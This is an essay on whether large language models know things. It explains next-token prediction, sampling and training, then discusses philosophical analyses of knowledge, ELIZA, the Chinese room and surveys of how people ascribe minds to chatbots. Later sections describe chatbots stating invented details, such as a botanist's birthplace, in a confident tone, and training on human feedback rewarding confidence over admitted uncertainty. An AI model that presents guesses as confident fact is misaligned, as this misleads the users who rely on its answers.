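# Do language models know things? Fluent speech and the inference to a knower behind it

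## What a chatbot does when it answers, and what knowing requires

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer questions about geography, law or medicine in full sentences, in the tone of someone who knows the subject, and people readily say that the chatbot "knew" the answer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is literally true. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know anything at present and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying they do not and 34% saying they do. In both groups, more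 people accepted that a language model could know something in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists) than said that models know things now.

A survey of that size doesn't settle who is right, but Fierro and colleagues found that part of the disagreement seems to come from slightly different definitions of knowledge. Anyone arguing the point therefore first needs to be clear about what a chatbot does when it answers and what knowing requires.

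### From the question to "Burundi"

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi, but he is often wrong about such things, so Alice asks BOT, a question-answering program with a language model inside it, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew.

Software places a passage that Alice never sees in front of her question. In Shanahan's version, this passage introduces a conversation between a user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and gives a couple of sample exchanges (the sum of 2 and 2, the birthplace of Einstein). Alice's question comes next, followed by a label showing that it is BOT's turn. Engineers now call the opening instructions a system prompt. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin,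 2026), gives a minimal example that describes a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and includes an instruction to answer concisely and correctly. Commercial system prompts can be very long.

The software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a numerical identifier. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each identifier into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers that adjust each one based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

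At the end of this computation the network outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Jurafsky and Martin show a model that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program builds an answer of any length by repeating these steps.

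How the program picks matters more than one might expect. It can always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Pure random drawing sometimes lands on a very unlikely token; lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* caricature the result as "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." A common compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the total. A setting called temperature, written T, also sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If s(w) is the network's raw score for token w, the program uses

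P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w′ in the vocabulary.

Some invented figures illustrate the effect on Alice's question. Suppose that at T = 1 the network gives "Burundi" 0.80, "Tanzania" 0.15 and "Uganda" 0.05, and ignore all other options. At T = 0.5, "Burundi" rises to about 0.96. At T = 2, it falls to about 0.59 and "Tanzania" rises to about 0.26. Even at T = 1, about 15 in every 100 people who asked would read that Tanzania lies to the south, in a sentence as fluent and assured as the correct one. Each answer is a single draw from a distribution that the user does not see.

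### What the two stages of training contribute

The high probability of "Burundi" comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, and not from a map of East Africa that someone entered by hand. In pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

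Training a model to predict text at this scale puts a good deal of information into its parameters. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has picked up a fact about Virginia Woolf, and one that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some arithmetic. A model that meets "The professor said that he" often enough may learn to connect professors with men. It learns facts and prejudices in the same way, because training favours whatever word came next in the text, whether or not the sentence was true.

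A network that has only been pretrained is awkward to question. The words "What country is south of Rwanda?" could open a quiz, in which case the most likely continuation is another question. Shanahan observes that a question followed directly by its answer, with no change of speaker marked, may be fairly improbable text, whereas a script in which Fred asks and Jane replies is a familiar pattern. The hidden passage in front of Alice's question uses this pattern to make the text look like a dialogue in which a correct answer comes next.

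Developers get the same result more dependably with a second stage of training. In instruction tuning, they train the network further on questions and commands paired with suitable responses (hundreds of thousands of them, according to Jurafsky and Martin). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the network's outputs, and further training makes it produce the preferred kind more often. Keller and Eisenmann describe a more recent step, in which developers train models to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before answering.

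Shanahan illustrates the effect of human ratings with an invented politician, Boris Frump. A network that has only been pretrained might complete "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or an obscenity. After raters have rewarded neutrality, it produces "a well-known politician", having learned what raters like to read but nothing new about Frump. Shanahan grants that feedback can also improve factual accuracy, but the information about Burundi comes mainly from pretraining, while training on human ratings mainly supplies the habit of answering questions politely and directly. The knowledgeable manner and the content therefore come largely from different stages of training, which is a reason to be careful about treating one as a sign of the other.

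### Who or what "it" is

When Alice says "it knew", the pronoun has at least three possible referents.

The *bare model* is the trained network alone. It takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next token. Separate software then picks that token, so strictly speaking the bare model does not produce the word "Burundi".

The *assistant system* is the whole product: the network, its hidden instructions, the record of the conversation, the software that picks tokens, and any attached search engine or calculator. People often don't distinguish the network from the system. Jurafsky and Martin note that "language model" can mean an agent that converses and acts or, in the technical sense, something that predicts words. Shanahan thinks it crucial to keep the two apart.

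The *character* is the speaker that the text portrays. The hidden passage describes BOT as clever and knowledgeable, and the sentences under BOT's name read as the words of such a speaker. Similarly, Jane tells Fred in the script that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but Jane need not exist. People disagree about which of these candidates does the speaking.

The character a chatbot plays, the network that generates its text and the whole system, including any search tool, can differ in what information they have. If a user tells a chatbot to play a schoolboy who failed geography, the boy may say that he has no idea what lies south of Rwanda, although the network's parameters are unchanged and still favour "Burundi" under other instructions. If a user asks about an election held last week, a system with a search tool may report the winner correctly, although its network finished training months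 before the vote. A claim that "the chatbot knows" or "doesn't know" something is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies whether they mean the character, the network or the whole system.

### What knowing requires

The knowledge at issue here is knowledge that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) presents the traditional analysis, on which a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and has justification for believing it.

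The chatbot's answer is true, since Burundi does lie south of Rwanda, but it is harder to establish that the chatbot believes it. The analysis requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to finding one answer fairly likely. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires this even in people. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford held that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it and never forgot it, but does not believe it. Others reply that Albert believes it without realizing, or that an answer this unsure does not express knowledge. To apply the belief condition to machines, Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing P when it assigns P high confidence compared with the alternatives.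 The comparison matters because a network may give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence.

The third condition is meant to exclude luck. If someone is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, they still did not know it would. Philosophers disagree about how to exclude luck. Internalists require the believer to have evidence, or reasons they can bring to mind. Reliabilists require only that the belief come from a process that generally produces true beliefs, as good eyesight and memory do. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies both standards to chatbots and concludes that they increasingly meet the reliabilist one but fail the internalist one, because they pass on information dependably without a reflective grasp of why it is true. But Hila's own standard for full knowledge is demanding, since it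 requires the knower to be aware of how reliable the belief is or to understand the reasoning behind it. Most people would not know how to justify their belief that five plus five is ten, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia counts it as knowledge.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are justified but true only by luck, much like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Nearly all philosophers in the field now accept that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but no proposed revision of the definition has won general agreement.

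Knowing *how* to do something may be different from knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a learner who watches a swimmer while an instructor truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now has a true belief about how to swim but might still be unable to do it. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that such skill is distinct from knowledge of facts; his opponents answer that it is knowledge of facts grasped in a practical way. A chatbot that reliably writes good English shows some sort of ability, but one could grant that it knows how to answer questions without granting that it knows where Burundi is.

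Storing information requires less than believing or knowing it. An atlas contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but nobody thinks the atlas believes it. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and that it encodes everyday knowledge no encyclopedia captures. In his view, the bare model still knows nothing about Burundi, because predicting the next word is different from knowing where a country is.

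Engineers often use "knowledge" in a sense closer to storage. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. People use the word similarly in everyday speech. A teacher who wants to find out how many pupils know the capital of Austria can count those who answer "Vienna" without asking for their reasons. This weaker sense is fine as long as no one draws conclusions from it that require the stronger one. It is also very easy to satisfy. With the invented figures above, a network at T = 1 would count as having mastered the Burundi question on four tries out of five.

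A small test by Fierro and colleagues shows how much the verdict can depend on the definition of knowledge. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also stated that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires beliefs that never contradict one another, but it does if knowledge requires a correct answer with sound reasons, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to go step by step. The first definition seems too strict, since plenty of people would give the same three answers, using "mammals don't lay eggs" as a general rule with a few exceptions. Among the philosophers in the survey, 49% disagreed with defining knowledge as coherent true belief, though the question left out the demand for coherence, which may have reduced support. The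 most popular definition in both groups was belief that comes from intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth, and there is no agreed test for that in a machine.

### Confidence and calibration

Bob said "I think it's Burundi", while BOT simply said that it was. Listeners use how sure a speaker sounds, so it matters whether that confidence is reliable. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 answers that a well-calibrated speaker gives at 70% confidence, about 70 should be right. The speaker is overconfident if only 50 are right and underconfident if 90 are. If the answers are independent, chance typically moves the count by four or five in either direction.

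A chatbot's confidence can mean what its text states, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "70%", or something researchers measure, such as the probability the network gives "Burundi" against rival answers. The two may disagree, and either may be badly calibrated. Measured confidence also needs careful interpretation, because the network may spread its probability over several wordings of one answer. A low probability for "Burundi" as the first token could mean only that the network was likely to start with "It is Burundi" instead.

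A chatbot can be well calibrated even if it gets few answers right and can barely tell which ones they are. Two chatbots might each get 50 of 100 questions right. The first gives every answer 50% confidence. The second gives 90% to half of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% to the other half, of which 5 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps Alice decide which answers to trust. Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal that a calibrated model's probability might serve as its justification, and so separate knowledge from mere belief. Calibration alone could not do this, since the first chatbot is calibrated too. Calibration is also a property of many answers taken together, not of the single answer Alice has.

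The question whether a chatbot knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a set of questions, which we need to ask separately about the bare model, the assistant system and the character. Does that candidate believe it, outright or at least with high confidence? Did a reliable process produce the belief, and can the candidate give grounds for it? If the candidate doesn't believe it, does it merely store the information? And could Alice have told any of this from the sentence on her screen?

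## Why fluent speech seems to need someone who knows

Alice had one sentence about Burundi to go on, and she took it to show that BOT knew some geography. If BOT were a person, few people would call this hasty. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The chatbot talks aptly about a subject. Its answers are relevant, detailed and mostly right, even when nobody prepared it for the question.
2. Talk like this comes from knowledge of the subject.
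3. So knowledge of the subject lies behind the chatbot's words.
4. Knowledge belongs to someone or something that has it.
5. So there is someone or something behind the chatbot's words that knows the subject.

The argument concludes that there is a hidden knower, a single subject behind the words that has the knowledge they display and perhaps more. People rarely go through the steps one by one. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that they use a rule of thumb, treating anything that produces fluent, responsive language as though it had a mind. For most of history this rule could hardly go wrong, because only people talked this way. The argument is also more plausible as an inference to the best explanation than as a proof. Knowledge is the usual cause of informed talk, so it is the first explanation to try.

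### What people's talk reveals about their knowledge

The premise that informed talk comes from knowledge is an empirical claim, and among people it is largely true. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people describe pictures from subjects such as basketball, classic rock and *The Lord of the Rings*, then take a 30-question quiz on each subject. People who got more than 90% of the questions right included about 1.7 specific facts in each description, such as the name "Stephen King" for a picture of him, while people who scored below 50% included about 0.55. The high scorers did not write noticeably more words.

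Another 160 people read descriptions by two writers at a time and guessed which writer had done better on the quiz. The descriptions had a median length of seven words. Readers were right 65% of the time when they saw one description from each writer and 74% of the time when they saw twelve, compared with 50% by chance. The 74% is close to the most anyone could expect, because a short quiz is a rough measure of knowledge. Bower and colleagues calculated that someone who had seen the results for half the questions would predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

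In *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025) help to explain why so little text is enough. They found that human knowledge is nested, so people who know a rare fact about a subject usually know the common facts too. They told 848 US adults that another participant had answered one question correctly, and asked them to guess which of 14 other questions on the same subject that participant had got right. About 49% came within two points of the true score, against 23% by chance. The people who knew least about the subject did nearly as well, at 46%, although those asked about American history could answer only about one question in 15 themselves. The paper mentions several likely causes of nesting, including that some rare knowledge builds on common knowledge, as differential geometry may build on calculus, and that textbooks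 cover some topics before others.

This is the best case for Alice's intuition. If Bob can name the country south of Rwanda, he can probably also find Kenya on a map, because of how people usually learn such things.

Even when judging other people, readers can treat false details as signs of knowledge. About 14% of the specific statements in Bower and colleagues' descriptions were false. The researchers estimated that each extra true detail multiplied the odds that a reader would pick its writer by about 1.4. An extra false detail multiplied the odds by about 1.15 for readers who had scored 50% on the quiz, and made almost no difference for those who had scored 90%. Novices' judgments suffered little from giving this credit, because false details were nearly neutral evidence about a writer's knowledge. For example, someone who thinks that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park* has at least recognised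 Stephen King. But Bower and colleagues did not test what happens when false details are as common as true ones, and they suggest that fluency and detail may mislead people when they deal with chatbots.

Confidence is an even weaker cue. In Bangor University's *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (2022), a language researcher explains that confident speakers often know what they are talking about, but people can easily express certainty without expertise, and experts may know exactly what they can't be sure of.

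### Speech as evidence of a mind

The argument also claims that someone has the knowledge, and here it draws on an old idea about other minds. Nobody observes another person's thoughts directly, and much of our evidence for them is what the person says. Descartes went further and held that the apt use of words or other signs was the only reliable outward indication of thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that he accepted that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but denied that it could arrange words to suit the endless variety of circumstances to which people can respond.

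In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a conversational test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He meant it to replace the question "Can machines think?" and did not claim that winning it was the definition of thinking.

Turing also responded to the worry that a machine might only be repeating phrases. Examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". When asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. When asked about "a winter's day", which would scan, it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Follow-up questions like these quickly go beyond anything a candidate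 could have rehearsed, so the replies are much better evidence of understanding than a single polished answer.

In 1992, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that if we had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would not need to see him to infer that he had a mind. If a machine could correspond with us in the same way, he thought it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind merely because it was a machine. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues quote him in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) to defend ascribing minds to chatbots by default, until evidence defeats the ascription.

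Harnad's example is a convincing argument against prejudice about bodies. It should not matter whether the pen-pal has skin. But when the pen-pal is human, we have evidence beyond the letters, because we know that people learn words while dealing with the things and people the words are about. With a machine we lack that background, but we can sometimes look inside. Three well-known cases, one real and two imaginary, concern what we might find there.

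### ELIZA

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that ran scripts, the most famous of which imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and chose the one ranked highest. It then tried the templates attached to that keyword until one fitted, used that template to split the sentence into pieces, and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply, swapping words like "my" and "your" where needed.

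Suppose someone types "It seems that you hate me." One template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". Here the piece between "you" and "me" is "hate", so the program inserts it between "What makes you think I" and "you", and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle "admire" or a nonsense verb the same way, because no rule depends on what the word means.

If the program found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or return to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a user mentions that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies." The program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. It had stored the earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", and it reused the sentence when it found no keyword,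 but a reader may well see an attentive listener making a connection.

Weizenbaum had his program play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Users of the program likewise supplied the knowledge and purpose behind its replies themselves.

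People responded more strongly than Weizenbaum had expected. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking". In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) asks whether that phrase was fair. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it replies in ordinary language.

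ELIZA shows that people can feel understood when nothing has understood them. But it is a poor counterexample to the premise that informed talk comes from knowledge, because ELIZA's talk was not informed. If Alice had typed her question about Rwanda, the therapist script would have returned something like "Why do you ask?" The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking with an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline over long conversations with language models, and that even perfect consistency would not show that users are right to see a mind, since a better program might only produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

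The second objection is correct up to a point, but taken too far it would rule out Turing's follow-up questions as evidence about anyone, including students. A system that correctly answers a long series of unrehearsed questions about East Africa has something ELIZA lacked, which must include at least information about East Africa.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a large rule book written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes in response, and passes the result back. The rules are so good that readers outside take the replies for those of a native speaker.

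Suppose one slip asks which country is south of Rwanda, and the man copies out the characters for Burundi. He doesn't know that he has answered a question, let alone one about Africa. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man runs the program and understands no Chinese.

The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system might understand Chinese although the man does not, just as a person understands English although nobody expects a single neuron to. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

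Defenders of the reply do not think this settles the matter. The man might have no idea what lies south of Rwanda when asked in English, yet answer correctly when asked in Chinese. His head would then hold two separate stocks of information, and his report about the first would tell us little about the second. Both sides rely on intuitions about a person who has memorised enough rules to hold any conversation in Chinese. No human memory comes close to this, so we have reason not to put much weight on those intuitions.

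The Chinese room matters to the argument from speech mainly because it shows that whatever produces the words can be different from whatever has the knowledge. The man corresponds to the computer chips that carry out a network's arithmetic, and few people believe that the chips know geography. The systems reply corresponds to saying that the assistant system knows it. But somebody who knew Chinese must have helped to write the rules, so knowledge would lie behind the words even if nothing inside the room had any. Similarly, people who knew where Burundi is wrote much of the text on which a language model trained, so one can accept that knowledge lies behind the chatbot's answer without accepting that the chatbot has it.

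### Block's machine and the size of the table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour of typing. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would do well in Turing's game, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

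An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Consider a much smaller table, with one entry for every possible input of exactly 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of entries is

50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^14 entries. Most of these inputs are gibberish, and Block's programmers would leave them out, but this does not help for long. If there were only two sensible choices for each token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens could still go in 2^1000 ways, which is about 10^301.

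Block replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. That is a good reply if the question is whether intelligence can be *defined* as the ability to talk sensibly. It is much weaker against Alice, who wants to explain the answer in front of her and can ignore any machine too large to fit in the universe. Even a network as large as Llama 3.1 405B cannot contain such a table. If a network of that size answers a huge range of new questions well, it must compute most of the answers from something far more compact than a list.

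But the size of the table is not enough for Alice to conclude that there is a knower. A list of a million common questions with their answers takes up very little space, so a network could have memorised the reply to any familiar question, and the one about Rwanda may well be familiar. A compact method is also not the same as knowledge. A pocket calculator can multiply any two eight-digit numbers, about 10^16 possible pairs, without a table of products, but few people would say that it believes any of its results.

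### Who ascribes minds to chatbots, and what changes it

Most research on how people see chatbots concerns consciousness, which is different from knowledge. In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked US participants (300, according to the firm TrendWatching) to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), reports that two-thirds ascribed some degree of consciousness to such tools. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used the tools more often were more likely to do so, and that the participants did not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist would.

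A later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), surveyed 410 US adults in July and August 2024. It used the same scale and also asked about other mental states. This time 57% gave ChatGPT a rating above the minimum, but the median rating was 6 out of 100, so many of these people were barely leaving open the possibility that it is conscious.

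The ratings for "intelligence", a group of ten capacities that included knowing, memory and reasoning, matter more here. They averaged 59 out of 100, while ten capacities for "experience", such as fear, hope and pleasure, averaged 12. People evidently credit a chatbot with something like knowledge while denying that it feels anything, so figures about consciousness are a bad guide to how many would say that it knows things.

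The content of a chatbot's text also affects the two judgments differently. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious, although the same cue sometimes raised one person's rating and lowered another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong" raise such ratings. Technical experts can form this impression too. In 2022 a Google engineer said that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, citing its apparent ability to discuss emotions and morality. Google rejected the claim.

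Other people's descriptions of chatbots also affect which mental capacities people attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data. The remaining part presented language models as machines with internal mechanics, as tools for particular tasks, or as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated models on 40 mental capacities using seven-point scales.

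The companion video raised the ratings of mental capacities above those of every other group, including people who had watched no video. The machine and tool videos affected other attitudes, such as trust, but did not lower these ratings. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 participants. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

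Unsurprisingly, people agree more with a claim after watching a video that presents it, and some may have been giving the answer they thought was expected. But the models were the same for every group. If a few minutes of framing can change how much of a mind people see in them, that impression depends on more than the models' answers.

### Do people believe what they say about chatbots?

Peters objects to how researchers usually treat survey answers, as reports of what people think, because the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" can express at least ten attitudes, only some of which are beliefs. A company may use such language to attract customers. The owners of Replika, a companion chatbot, market it as an "empathetic friend" but state on another page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online fan community may be showing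 loyalty to the group. Someone else may be playing along, as readers do with fictional characters, or may treat a chatbot as conscious out of caution without judging that it is. The strongest attitudes are firm beliefs and delusions.

To tell these apart, Peters looks at whether people treat the claim as true when they reason and make decisions, and whether they hold on to it despite contrary evidence. The 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues partly tests the first. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their own. (The answers actually came from earlier human participants, and about 62% were right.) When the advice conflicted with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time, and those who had rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence switched more. The intelligence ratings therefore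 reflected more than politeness. People who gave higher ratings for consciousness did not switch more, but this tells us little about whether they meant those ratings, because being conscious doesn't make an adviser good at geography.

People may also speak of minds without believing in them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge have none, most robustly when the systems produce language and respond to what users type. One explanation is that people speak loosely, as when they say a car "doesn't want" to start. Another is that the impression persists whatever people believe, just as a cloud still looks like a face to someone who knows it is a cloud. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the word for seeing faces in random patterns. Weizenbaum's secretary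 fits the second explanation better, since she acted on the impression.

When Alice says "it knew", she could be doing any of these things, and asking her to rate a chatbot from 1 to 100 would not reveal which. This matters less to her argument than it might seem, because whether the argument succeeds depends on its premises, not on how many people accept its conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues, who defend ascribing some mental states to chatbots, concede that everyone who sees a mind in a language model could be mistaken.

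### The step that fails for language models

The weakest premise is that informed talk comes from knowledge of the subject. This is mostly true of people, because they learn how to talk about a subject while learning facts about it. A medical student picks up how doctors talk about kidneys while learning about kidneys. A network that learns to predict text can learn the way of talking without the facts, because the way of talking appears in text far more often. Short biographies follow the same pattern in a great many documents, while the birth year of an obscure botanist may appear in only one document or in none.

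Suppose Alice asks BOT when and where this botanist was born. The network's probabilities for the next token add up to 1 whether or not the training text contained the answer. The wording so far makes a year likely to come next. With nothing to favour any particular year, the network might spread its probability over several decades, giving no single year more than 3%. The program picks one anyway, then picks a town in the same way. Alice reads that the botanist was born in Leeds in 1834, in a sentence with the same form and tone as one about Charles Darwin.

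A model can learn to say "I don't know" in such cases, but developers have to train this habit, and their methods can also discourage it. Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that language models often fail to express uncertainty. One possible reason it gives is that people generally prefer answers that sound confident, so training on human feedback rewards them. The problem extends beyond questions about obscure botanists. Bower and colleagues cite research on search engines that write their own answers, which found that the answers often looked fluent and informative but frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations.

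An invented year is a specific detail, and readers in Bower and colleagues' experiment took specific details as a sign of knowledge. Novices gave credit for such details even when they were false. One rare fact is also weaker evidence of wider knowledge in a model than in a person. Language models that could discuss law or medicine have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which nobody would expect a lawyer to find hard. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this failure to the way software cuts the word into tokens.

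People sometimes confidently report details they have no grounds for. In a standard memory experiment, participants study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later report having seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Grzankowski and colleagues compare some of models' false statements to these errors, and point out that we don't conclude from the errors that the participants have no other way of thinking. By the same reasoning, the botanist's invented birthplace does not show that the network lacks information about Burundi. The network can produce both answers in the same assured tone, so Alice cannot tell from the tone which is based on any information.

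## The view that predicting text is not knowing

A chatbot produces "Burundi" by the same steps that produce the botanist's invented birthplace. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that the network knows nothing, even when its answer is right. They hold a version of deflationism, the view that it is a mistake to ascribe mental states such as knowledge or belief to language models. Inflationists think that at least some of these ascriptions are correct. Deflationists have several separate arguments, some much better than others.

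### Bob's answer and BOT's

Shanahan begins with an example in which Bob tells Alice "I think it's Burundi". Bob understands that a person asked him a question, that she will hear his answer and that it may change what she believes. After many years together, he also has a fair idea of what she already knows and what she wants to find out. If she doubts him, he can check his answer against something outside himself by looking at a map, asking someone who knows the region, or arguing the point with her.

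BOT, in the simple form that Shanahan describes, has no idea that a person is reading and no way to find out whether a sentence is true. He therefore accepts Alice's remark that they both "knew" only as shorthand, like saying that a phone "thinks" we're in the car park. The shorthand is harmless with phones because nobody takes it literally, but people may well mean it literally when they talk about chatbots.

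Shanahan illustrates his argument about the bare model with a nursery rhyme. Given "Twinkle, twinkle", a network will most likely continue with "little star". One might say it knows that "little" usually comes next, but it can't know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't express a thought. Likewise, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". He adds that a network completes the nursery rhyme in the same way as a sentence about the first person on the Moon or one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although only the Moon landing is a fact about the real world.

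The rhyme shows that knowing which word comes next is different from knowing a fact, but a good predictor of words may still know the fact and use it to get the word right. If Alice covers the last word of a sentence about Africa in an atlas and asks Bob to guess it, he will use what he knows about Africa. "Twinkle, twinkle" is unusual because there is nothing to know about it except the words.

Shanahan considers whether a network, in learning to predict text, might develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He replies that the network only models which words follow which, so its mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. He therefore compares it to an encyclopedia, since "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech. The comparison is fair about belief but understates what a network does. A network can sometimes combine two pieces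 of information to answer a question that neither covers, which an encyclopedia cannot do. Researchers can also investigate whether a network contains internal signals that separate true sentences from false ones.

Shanahan sees no category mistake in asking whether a whole system has beliefs, but he still answers no for the assistant system BOT. He argues that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. BOT cannot do this, nor can it settle a disagreement with other speakers by looking with them at the thing in dispute. The evidence requirement supports his case much more strongly than the nursery rhyme does, and it would still apply if a network's internal mechanisms turned out to be very sophisticated.

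He explicitly leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs and whether models' words have meaning, and he defends no theory of what belief is. When he asks whether BOT "really" knows, he means whether we would still want to use the word after learning how BOT works. He finds it harder to say whether models reason, since logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without ever having encountered a squirgle. In later work he describes chatbots as playing roles, which is a different way of resisting the idea of a knower.

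### What the training objective settles

"It was only trained to predict the next word" is probably the most common deflationist argument. Grzankowski and colleagues class it with other arguments from causal history, which come in two forms. According to the first, training already explains why BOT produced its sentence, so a belief about Burundi is superfluous. According to the second, a system with this history cannot have beliefs or understanding at all.

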